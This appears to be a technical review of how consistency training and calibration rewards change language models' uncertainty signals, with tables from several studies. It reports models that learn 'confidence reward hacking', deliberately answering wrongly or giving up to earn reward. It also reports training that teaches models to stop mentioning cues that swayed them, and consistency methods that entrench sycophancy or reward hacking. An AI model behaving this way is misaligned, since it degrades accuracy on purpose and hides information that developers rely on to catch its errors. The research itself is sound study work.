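Rewarding a model for giving the same answer each time it is sampled on a prompt makes that agreement less useful for finding errors. A developer could still ask the question in different words and check whether the answer changes. But developers also train against this variation, because users reasonably expect the same answer however they phrase a question.

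### What rewording can reveal

Suppose a model always answers 1842 to "When was the town founded?" and always answers 1832 to "In what year did settlers establish the town?" Sampling either question repeatedly gives perfect agreement and a semantic entropy of 0. Pooling the answers to both gives ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In general, if p_j is the distribution of answers to wording j and p̄ is the average of these distributions,

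H(p̄) = average of H(p_j) + average of KL(p_j ‖ p̄).

Sampling one prompt repeatedly estimates a single H(p_j), the entropy of the answers to that wording. The KL term measures how much the answers differ between wordings, so estimating it requires rewording the question. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, such as 1842, to every wording, both terms are zero and the error goes undetected.

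*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that a sample from a new paraphrase adds more information than another from the same paraphrase. The gain in error detection is less consistent. Tong and colleagues' measure, Semantic Reformulation Entropy, pools eight answers from each rewording. With their improved grouping of answers already in place, adding the rewordings raised AUROC for Qwen3-14B from 0.701 to 0.754 on SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages, here asked without the passage) and from 0.833 to 0.887 on TriviaQA. For Llama3-8B, the gains were 0.005 and 0.001. Rewording helped neither model when the passage was provided.

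Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared uncertainty signals on 16 models and six benchmarks. Consistency across paraphrases had a slightly lower average AUROC than repeated sampling on all six. It worked better to put a neutral sentence in front of the question and measure how far the answers shifted. For example, they put a sentence about tourists visiting a castle before a problem about visitor numbers. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, AUROC was 0.841 for paraphrases, 0.861 for repeated sampling and 0.917 for the neutral sentence. So varying the prompt can reveal extra errors, but paraphrasing may not be the best way to vary it.

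### How consistency training works

The developer makes variants of each prompt, chooses what should stay the same, and penalizes any difference. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general loss as

L = E[d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))],

where τ₁ and τ₂ are two variants of prompt x, f is the output or internal state that should stay the same, and d is a measure of distance. The correct answer does not appear in it.

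For yes/no questions, f can be the model's probabilities for the two answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used the symmetric loss ½[KL(p ‖ p′) + KL(p′ ‖ p)], where p and p′ are the probabilities under the original and the paraphrase. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% under one wording and 40% under the other, the loss is 0.65. The loss is zero whenever p and p′ match, whether the model answers "yes" to both wordings or "no" to both. They trained MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. With this loss alone, it learned to answer "yes" to every question, and accuracy fell to chance. They prevented this by adding a term that rewards the correct answer, which requires labels.

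Another approach fixes the target in advance. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the developer samples a response y from the original model on a clean prompt x, then fine-tunes the model to give y on the altered prompt x′. The loss is −log π(y | x′), where π is the probability under the model being trained. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead penalizes ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖², the squared distance between the activations of the model being trained on the altered prompt and those of the original model on the clean one. This penalty is averaged over layers and over the tokens in the prompts' shared ending.

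How much a model's answers to reworded questions still disagree after training depends on the target answers. Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% on the clean prompt, but A 20% and B 80% on a paraphrase. If we sample one answer to each wording, the two will differ 56% of the time. With enough sampled targets, BCT's loss is lowest when the model also answers A 60% of the time on the paraphrase. The two answers would then still differ 48% of the time, so most of the disagreement that signals doubt would remain. If the target is always the majority answer, disagreement goes to zero. Real BCT may fall between these two cases, since it often trains on a single sampled response per prompt.

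### Scoring answers against a paraphrase

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, use a majority answer as the target. In their method, first called Co-Reward, another model rewrites each question, and the model in training answers both versions eight times. An answer to the original earns 1 if it matches the majority answer to the paraphrase and 0 otherwise, and the same applies in reverse. (He and colleagues list the reward as the sum of the votes on both wordings, but the formula in *Co-rewarding* uses only the other wording's vote.)

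The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on 7,500 questions from the MATH dataset.

| Training reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Majority vote, original questions only | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Majority vote, originals and paraphrases | 80.2 | 93.5 | 49.7 | 15.6 |
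| Majority answer to the other wording | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, nearly all of the improvement came from adding the paraphrases as extra training questions, although Zhang and colleagues credit the exchange of labels between wordings. Exchanging labels raised scores by 1.0 points on MATH-500 and 1.5 on AMC, but lowered them by 0.5 on AIME. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it raised the MATH-500 score by 2.2 points but lowered the GSM8K score by about 1.

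The exchange makes it harder for a model to settle on an answer that is popular under only one wording. If the two majorities differ, the reward pushes each wording's answers toward the other's majority, and these pushes probably partly cancel because the model answers both wordings with the same weights. But if both wordings share a wrong majority, the reward is the same as under an ordinary majority vote and multiplies the odds of the error in the same way. One model trained on ordinary majority votes correctly worked out an answer of 142, then gave 0 as its final answer. A model that answered 0 to everything would also earn full reward under Co-Reward.

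Training with Co-Reward stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,100 math questions. Another version of the method, which uses no paraphrases and takes its labels from a slowly updated copy of the model, stayed stable on both. This suggests stability depends more on separating the labels from the current model than on rewording the questions. The experiments measured accuracy but did not test whether disagreement between wordings still indicated errors.

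### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind used BCT and ACT against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They took multiple-choice questions and added a line in which the user favors a wrong option. The clean prompt was the question without that line.

An initial experiment tested whether matching activations would help. Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong answer 49% of the time when it read the altered prompt normally, and 86% of the time when the clean prompt's activations were copied in. ACT is meant to train this effect into the model's weights.

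They compared both methods with two baselines. One was fine-tuning on old answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the other was DPO, with the response to the clean prompt preferred over the response to the altered prompt. In the table, "resists" is the percentage of questions on which the model did not pick the user's wrong answer, and "accuracy" is its score on unaltered questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

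| Method | Gemma 3 27B: resists | Accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash: resists | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.8 | 81.4 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| Old answers | 73.0 | 79.7 | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| DPO | 72.5 | 82.9 | 73.0 | 89.6 |
| ACT | 80.1 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| BCT | 79.5 | 82.3 | 89.2 | 89.1 |

Both consistency methods, BCT and ACT, worked well on Gemma. On Gemini, which was already resistant, BCT raised resistance by about three points and lowered accuracy by about one, while ACT's gain was within the margin of error. DPO was the best method on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, but produced the least resistance on Gemini.

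BCT trains the model to repeat its answer to the clean prompt even when that answer is wrong. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency methods assume good behavior on the clean prompt and could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani found that this assumption matters when they applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT, to 108 models they had fine-tuned to misbehave. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, whereas two of the methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 80%. They think consistency training tends to remove behavior that changes easily with the prompt and to strengthen behavior that is stable. Factual errors may well follow the same pattern.

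### How training can hide errors

The table gives invented numbers for a model that is asked 100 questions, each in several wordings. Any change of answer counts as a warning that the model may be wrong. The table shows the model before training and two possible results of training. In one, the model gives every rewording the same answer it gives to the original wording. In the other, it more often settles on the right answer.

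| | Before | Original answer spreads | Right answer usually spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | 60 | 71 | 80 |
| Consistent and wrong | 10 | 26 | 17 |
| Inconsistent, original wording answered right | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Inconsistent, original wording answered wrong | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy on the original wording | 72% | 72% | 81% |
| Errors with a warning | 18 of 28 | 2 of 28 | 2 of 19 |
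| AUROC of the warning | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

In both cases, inconsistency falls from 30% to 3%, which would look like a success. If the original answers spread, the model makes as many mistakes as before, but 26 of them come without a warning, up from 10. If the right answers usually spread, accuracy rises by nine points, but errors without a warning still rise from 10 to 17. Whether the training helps overall depends on how the developer uses warnings. A product that sends doubtful answers to a person might be better off with the untrained model.

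### Which variation should training remove?

Some variation in a model's answers, such as "Paris" versus "It's Paris", doesn't reflect uncertainty, and removing it does no harm. But if the model answers 1832 to one wording of a question and 1842 to another, that suggests it doesn't know the date. Training can make its answers consistent without teaching it the correct date.

A user's opinion is a less clear case. It shouldn't change the answer to a factual question, so training a model to ignore it is an improvement. But a model is probably more likely to give in to the user when it is unsure, so giving in would also be a sign of doubt. Irpan and colleagues did not test this.

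Training for consistency can also remove more than the developer intended. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that after BCT, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B were much less likely to mention a misleading cue when it had changed their answer. The clean response never mentions a cue, so copying it teaches the model not to mention one.

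Their alternative bases the reward only on the final choice. Suppose the model picks the suggested option in 40% of samples with the cue and 5% without it. Let T be 1 if a response picks that option and 0 otherwise. The reward is −(0.40 − 0.05)(T − 0.40), which is −0.21 for following the suggestion and +0.14 for not following it. The reward is zero when the two rates match, so a model that was split between answers without the cue can stay split. On the types of cue not used in training, this method reduced sycophancy at least as much as BCT, without a significant drop in how often the models mentioned the cue.

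### Does disagreement still indicate errors afterwards?

No study appears to have reported the AUROC of cross-prompt disagreement both before and after consistency training, so any answer must be inferred from other measurements.

When Sadanandan and Behzadan added the accuracy term, training was followed by a drop from 23 to 7 in the number of questions whose answer flipped under paraphrase, out of 158 about chest X-rays, while the number of wrong answers rose from 25 to 28. Disagreement between paraphrases could therefore catch at most 7 of the 28 errors after training, compared with as many as 23 of the 25 before.

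Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, report enough counts to calculate AUROC. They tested MedGemma and the radiology model LLaVA-Rad on PadChest, a Spanish chest X-ray dataset, before and after training the models for consistency on other X-rays. In the figures below, a question is flagged if any paraphrase changes the answer. For a yes/no flag, AUROC is the average of the share of errors flagged and the share of correct answers not flagged.

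| Model | Accuracy | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, untrained | 42% | 419 of 497 | 284 of 364 | 0.53 |
| MedGemma, 5 layers trained | 72% | 225 of 244 | 150 of 617 | 0.84 |
| MedGemma, all 34 layers trained | 41% | 136 of 504 | 69 of 357 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-Rad, untrained | 83% | 1 of 127 | 10 of 605 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA-Rad, trained | 62% | 38 of 280 | 148 of 452 | 0.40 |

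Training five layers of MedGemma made disagreement between its answers to reworded questions a much better error signal. Training all 34 layers made the model even more consistent, but raised the number of unflagged errors from 78 to 368. A model can become consistent by ignoring the image. With all 34 layers trained, about 61% of answers stayed the same under every paraphrase and without the X-ray, compared with 9% for the untrained model. After training, LLaVA-Rad's flag was worse than guessing, and its answers to these questions flipped more often than before.

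These figures are weak evidence about ordinary use. The PadChest questions come from a "flip bank", which suggests the researchers selected them for unstable answers. That could explain why the untrained MedGemma flipped on 82% of them, which left its flag little chance to separate right answers from wrong ones. "Yes" was also the correct answer to 81% of the questions, so always saying "yes" would have been more accurate than any of the MedGemma models. Still, the two MedGemma runs used the same training objective and both reduced flips, but the signal improved greatly in one and barely changed in the other. A developer therefore can't tell from a lower flip rate whether disagreement still works as a signal.

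*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, to give the same verdict on paraphrases. Accuracy improved, and the expected calibration error of the models' own confidence scores fell by up to 40%. So training away disagreement doesn't have to damage every uncertainty signal, and may improve some it doesn't directly target.

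## Can a reward make a model's stated confidence accurate?

Rewards for agreement and losses for consistency don't depend on whether an answer is correct. A developer with an answer key can instead have the model state its confidence in each answer, then score that confidence against whether the answer is correct. Training then directly targets the stated confidence, and a well-designed reward lowers the model's score when it overstates its confidence.

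### Guessing under a correctness-only reward

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing has the higher average reward however small p is. The reward also doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so a model loses nothing by claiming 99% on a question it gets right one time in ten. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average confidence of Qwen3-8B rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 under such training.

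### Adding a Brier term

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a small change called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = z − (q − z)².

The squared term is the Brier score of a single answer. At a confidence of 0.9, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 0.1, the rewards are 0.19 and −0.01.

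If a model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, its expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Lower scores are better. Only the second term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

With the Brier term alone, though, a model can get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence. A model that accurately states its probability of being correct, p, scores −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.24 when p is 0.4 and 0 when p is 0. Adding the point for correctness changes the total to p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so an answer that is more likely to be correct always scores higher. When Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and continued with the Brier term alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers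 with zero confidence, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy fell to 0%.

The reward also encourages a model to state higher confidence on questions it is more likely to answer correctly. Suppose its chance of being correct is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the rest. Always stating 0.6 gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but the average reward per question is 0.09 lower than for stating 0.9 and 0.3.

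### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on two datasets. One had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs so that the model had to detect missing evidence. The other dataset had 15,000 Big-Math problems with numerical answers.

The researchers compared RLCR with training a model for correctness alone and then asking for its confidence. They also tried three ways to recover a better signal from the correctness-trained model: fine-tuning a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to predict which answers were right, fitting a linear probe, and averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens. "Elsewhere" in the table is the average over six other question sets for the HotpotQA models and five for the Big-Math models.

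| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Untrained | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| | Same, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| | Same, with probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
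| | Same, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Big-Math | Untrained | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| | Same, with classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy on the training task by less than one point. Other methods sometimes ranked answers better on that task. On mathematics, the classifier separated right from wrong answers much better than RLCR did. On HotpotQA, token probabilities ranked answers slightly better than RLCR, though they were badly overconfident. RLCR's advantage is clearest on kinds of questions outside the training task, where the classifier lost most of its ability to tell right answers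 from wrong ones.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis.

The size of the gain depends on the model. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR gave an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.38 for correctness-only training. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36. AUROC was only 0.58 for both models.

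### Why some accuracy scores and confidence scores don't mix

The Brier score isn't the only proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and it also makes honesty the best choice for any given answer. Added to the correctness point, it gives an honest model

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The slope of this sum is 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative until p reaches 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. Below that point, a model's expected reward falls as it becomes more likely to be right. The sum reaches its minimum of −0.31 there and returns to 0 when p is about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so it earns more on average than an honest attempt on any question the model has less than about a 65% chance of getting right.

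Giving the Brier term more weight reopens the same loophole. With weight k, an honest model's expected reward is p − kp(1 − p). If k is greater than 1, this reward falls as p rises from 0 to (k − 1)/(2k) and stays negative until p = (k − 1)/k. For k = 2, those points are 0.25 and 0.5. If k is 1 or less, the reward never falls as p rises. The table gives an honest model's expected reward under each formula.

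| Chance of being right | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier only | 0 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 0 | −0.08 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 0 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |

Damani and colleagues prove that, in general, the reward for being right must be at least the largest advantage the confidence score can give a wrong answer over a right one at the same stated confidence. For the Brier score that advantage is 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0. No finite reward is enough in that case, so they require a bounded score. A larger reward still shrinks the problem. With 5 points for a right answer instead of 1, the logarithmic sum falls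 only while p is below 0.7%.

In a guessing game designed to test this, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options. It could then predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time, for an accuracy of 0% and an ECE of 0. When trained with the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, though, training with the logarithmic score didn't cause this behavior. The model reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, both slightly worse than with the Brier score.

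### Confidence reward hacking

Damani and colleagues found the loophole in a toy game, but they found no model using it when they trained for both accuracy and calibration on an ordinary dataset. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found several models that did, in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They use the term "confidence reward hacking" for when a model deliberately answers wrongly, or declines to answer, because reporting low confidence earns more reward than trying to answer correctly.

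They write the reward for a right answer at stated confidence c as f(c) and for a wrong answer as g(c), which covers rewards where the value of being right depends on the confidence. A reward can't be gamed if it meets three requirements: f rises and g falls as c rises; stating the true probability earns the most; and an honest model earns more as its chance of being right goes up. If ties are allowed, they prove that a smooth pair of functions meets all three exactly when

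f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 for all c between 0 and 1, and f(0) ≥ g(0).

The equality rearranges to c·f′(c) + (1 − c)·g′(c) = 0, so the model doesn't increase its expected reward by moving its confidence slightly away from the true probability of being right. The sign makes f rise and g fall, so f − g is smallest at zero confidence, and it's enough to check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one there. (For functions like the logarithm, f(0) means the limit.) RLCR's reward passes because both earn 0. With a Brier weight of 2, the reward fails because a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

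Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with many such rewards on versions of HotpotQA and two mathematics datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of these rewards. The hybrid reward, with f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), also meets the conditions.

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy | Big-Math, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
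| Correctness + Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Hybrid | 61.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 | 33.1 | 31.7 |

On HotpotQA-Modified, the double Brier weight reduced the model's right answers by about 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. The theory predicts this difference, because giving up is worthwhile only when the chance of success is low. The logarithmic reward, which has a higher break-even point, did more damage. A developer who watched only overall accuracy could miss this selective failure if accuracy on easy questions was still improving.

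The theory doesn't predict when a model will find the loophole. Both faulty rewards destroyed accuracy on DeepMath, but the double Brier weight had almost no effect on Big-Math, even though the model solved only 32% of the hard problems. Perhaps that average combines many problems the model nearly always solves with many it almost never solves, in which case exploiting the loophole would add little reward on either kind. Tan and colleagues leave the question open.

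Some of the lost accuracy also arguably comes from good behavior. The models that gave up sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence, which Tan and colleagues count as wrong. A user may well prefer "Unknown" to a guess when the relevant paragraph is missing. But the reward gives the same incentive to answer "Unknown" on questions the model has a 40% chance of getting right, and it discourages the model from learning to solve them.

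Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good training either. The hybrid reward cannot be gamed, but training on it lowered scores on the easy DeepMath problems by 20 points. One possible reason is that it gives very little extra reward for being right at low confidence. At c = 0.1, a right answer gets 0.11 more reward than a wrong one, compared with 0.20 more under RLCR's reward and 1 more under the correctness-only reward.

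The choice of reward also affects whether the remaining errors in a model's stated confidence tend toward overconfidence or underconfidence. RLCR's reward penalizes both equally when they are the same size, but Tan and colleagues designed other rewards that penalize one less than the other. Models trained with rewards that were more lenient toward overconfidence were generally more overconfident, as intended.

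### Does calibration cost accuracy?

At stated confidence q, RLCR gives a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, a difference of 2q. At 5% confidence, a right answer therefore gets only 0.1 more reward than a wrong one, a tenth of the difference under correctness-only training. The reward still favors right answers, but only weakly on hard questions, where reinforcement learning could teach the model the most.

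Reported accuracy losses from RLCR vary. Damani and colleagues found losses of less than a point on the training tasks. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained the same base model on Big-Math and found that RLCR scored 2.0 points lower than correctness-only training across six mathematics benchmarks. The loss was 7.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Ma and colleagues also report a loss with RLCR. Their own method, DCPO, matched the accuracy of correctness-only training on Qwen3-8B and beat RLCR by an average of 4.3 points on five mathematics benchmarks.

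Ma and colleagues argue that a trade-off is unavoidable if one reward covers both accuracy and calibration. For an overconfident model, they prove that the update direction that most improves accuracy worsens calibration, because right answers tend to come with higher confidence and favoring them raises average confidence. But the proof holds accuracy fixed when it measures the change in calibration. If accuracy is allowed to change too, and calibration error is the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, the conflict disappears. Shifting probability toward right answers raises accuracy at least as fast as average confidence, so the gap doesn't widen. I think the weak incentive on hard questions is a more convincing explanation, though nobody seems to have tested it directly.

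DCPO gives the reasoning tokens a reward for correctness and the confidence tokens a separate reward for calibration. The calibration reward doesn't apply to the answer, so the model can't earn it by answering badly. DCPO compares the stated confidence with both the outcome of the single answer and the share of right answers in the group of samples. The group average matters because, as Tan and colleagues note, DCPO uses the absolute gap, which isn't a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, claiming certainty gives an expected gap of 0.30 from the single outcome, while claiming 0.7 gives 0.42. When the comparison is with an average over many samples, the best claim is close to 0.7.

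Damani and colleagues tried a similar separation. They took a model already trained for correctness and trained only its analysis and confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0%, but AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suspect the finished model was a poor starting point. DCPO trains correctness and confidence together, which may be why it does better.

### ConfTuner, behavioral calibration and RL-ARC

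*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model's stated confidence without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question once, and a grader marks the answer right or wrong. The method then computes the expected Brier score from the probability the model assigns to each confidence level from 0% to 100%. This score is a smooth function of the model's weights, so training can lower it directly. Li and colleagues prove that this loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. The answers are fixed before training, so the loss does not reward bad answers.

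Training with ConfTuner took only 2,000 HotpotQA questions and four minutes on four graphics processors. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.480 to 0.041. On four other datasets, its average ECE fell from 0.226 to 0.125 and its average AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.66. Results were weaker for Qwen2.5-7B, whose ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.631 to 0.421. A proper scoring rule determines the best possible outcome of training, but a short run may not reach it.

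Behavioral calibration starts from how much error a user will tolerate. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first put a threshold t in the prompt and gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. At t = 0.8 a wrong answer loses 4 points, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if p, the probability of being right, is above 0.8. In training, however, the model hardly adjusted its refusals to the threshold and refused too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

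So they had the model state a confidence q instead, and averaged a rescaled version of the reward over all thresholds t, assuming the model answers only when q is at least t. With thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 2qz − q², which equals z − (q − z)², RLCR's reward. That reward therefore measures how well the stated confidence serves users, averaged over every possible tolerance for error.

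Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Compared with correctness-only training, accuracy rose from 36.1% to 39.5%, AUROC rose from 0.786 to 0.902, and smoothed ECE fell from 0.560 to 0.177. By contrast, accuracy fell in the comparisons by Ma and colleagues and by Lee and Lee.

They also tested a signal that ordinary training already produces. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. If the reward is correctness, minimizing the squared error of the critic's predictions amounts to minimizing a Brier score. The critic's predictions, which don't use any stated confidence, had a smoothed ECE of 0.061 and an AUROC of 0.881 on BeyondAIME.

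Another version has the model state a confidence for each claim in a solution, although the labels cover only the final answer. If the overall confidence is the product of these, a model can state 80% for each of ten steps and get 11% overall, so every step can look too reliable. Using the lowest confidence instead means the model has to give at least one step a low confidence to express doubt about the answer. This raised AUROC for individual claims from 0.617 in the untrained model to 0.788, compared with 0.741 for the product. GPT-5 judged which claims were right.

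RL-ARC, from October 2026, adds a second number, r, the model's confidence in its reasoning. It keeps RLCR's reward but subtracts a multiple of (q − r)² when the answer is right and a multiple of r² when the answer is wrong. Lee and Lee want the model to be confident in an answer only if it is also confident in its reasoning. They compared the methods after training on Big-Math, and the table shows averages over six sets of questions outside mathematics.

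| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Behavioral calibration | 47.0% | 0.51 | 0.22 | 51.4% | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| RLCR | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.20 | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.16 | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

RL-ARC had the lowest ECE with both models and lost less accuracy than RLCR. But with Qwen2.5-7B, it was no better than RLCR at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and neither was much better than guessing.

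With the extra terms, the model also no longer gets the highest reward by stating q = p. If both multiples equal λ, the reward is highest at q = p/(1 + λp(1 − p)), which is 0.40 when λ = 1 and p = 0.5. The reward therefore pushes stated confidence below p, which helps if a model is overconfident on unfamiliar questions and would hurt if it weren't. This can't be the whole explanation for the gains, because the version that kept only the penalty on wrong answers had the lowest ECE, 0.15, and its best q is still p. Perhaps training the model to doubt its reasoning also lowers the confidence it states in its answers.

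### What happens without good labels

All these methods rely on the label z to connect a model's confidence to the truth. A scoring rule trains the model to state accurate confidence in whatever the label measures, so when *TTCL* used the majority vote as the label, the model learned to predict the vote.

A developer without an answer key can still train a model's stated confidence toward another signal that was informative before training. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) show a model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and take the probability of the reply "True". They compare this probability with those for alternative answers to correct for the model's tendency to agree with anything, then move the stated confidence toward the corrected value in small steps. The probabilities come from a frozen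 copy of the model, so training can't inflate them. For Llama 3.2-3B, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.170 to 0.050, slightly lower than the training signal's own 0.065.

The training uses no labels, but Hedna and colleagues chose the four models they tested because this signal was better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. Checking that requires labels. A developer without labels can't know whether a new model meets this condition, and the model would learn any errors in the signal.

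*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement between samples as the target instead, and reports that this works well for reasoning models. On mathematics, training with only two samples per question gave an ECE close to that of taking 100 samples at test time, but clearly worse AUROC and Brier scores. Training on agreement would also teach a model to be highly confident in errors it repeats.

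Wrong labels are harder to notice. Suppose a grader rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. An answer with a 90% chance of being right then has a 72.5% chance of being marked right, so the model learns to state 72.5%. For an answer with a 30% chance, it learns to state 27.5%. If the grader's error rates are the same for every question, the model's confidence still ranks answers in the same order, so AUROC measured against the truth need not fall. If developers measure ECE with the same grader, the model's calibration looks perfect.

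Real graders make mistakes on particular kinds of answers. In an example from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a grader that compares text rejects 1/e² − 1/6 because the answer key has (6 − e²)/(6e²), which is the same number. A model trained with that grader would learn to give lower confidence to correct answers written in unusual forms, which damages the ranking too. The paper studies how much grading noise reinforcement learning for coding can tolerate, but noise that does little harm to a model's accuracy could still distort its confidence. Damani and colleagues avoided the problem on Big-Math by keeping only problems with numerical answers, after finding that noisy grading could make training unstable. Many questions people ask a chatbot have no answer that a program can check so easily.

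Calibration learned in one domain may not carry over to another. Damani and colleagues' model trained on Big-Math had an average Brier score of 0.28 on other kinds of questions, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%. A low ECE can also be luck. On CommonsenseQA, where every method was about 90% accurate, the model trained for correctness looked well calibrated because it stated 85% to 100% confidence on every question.

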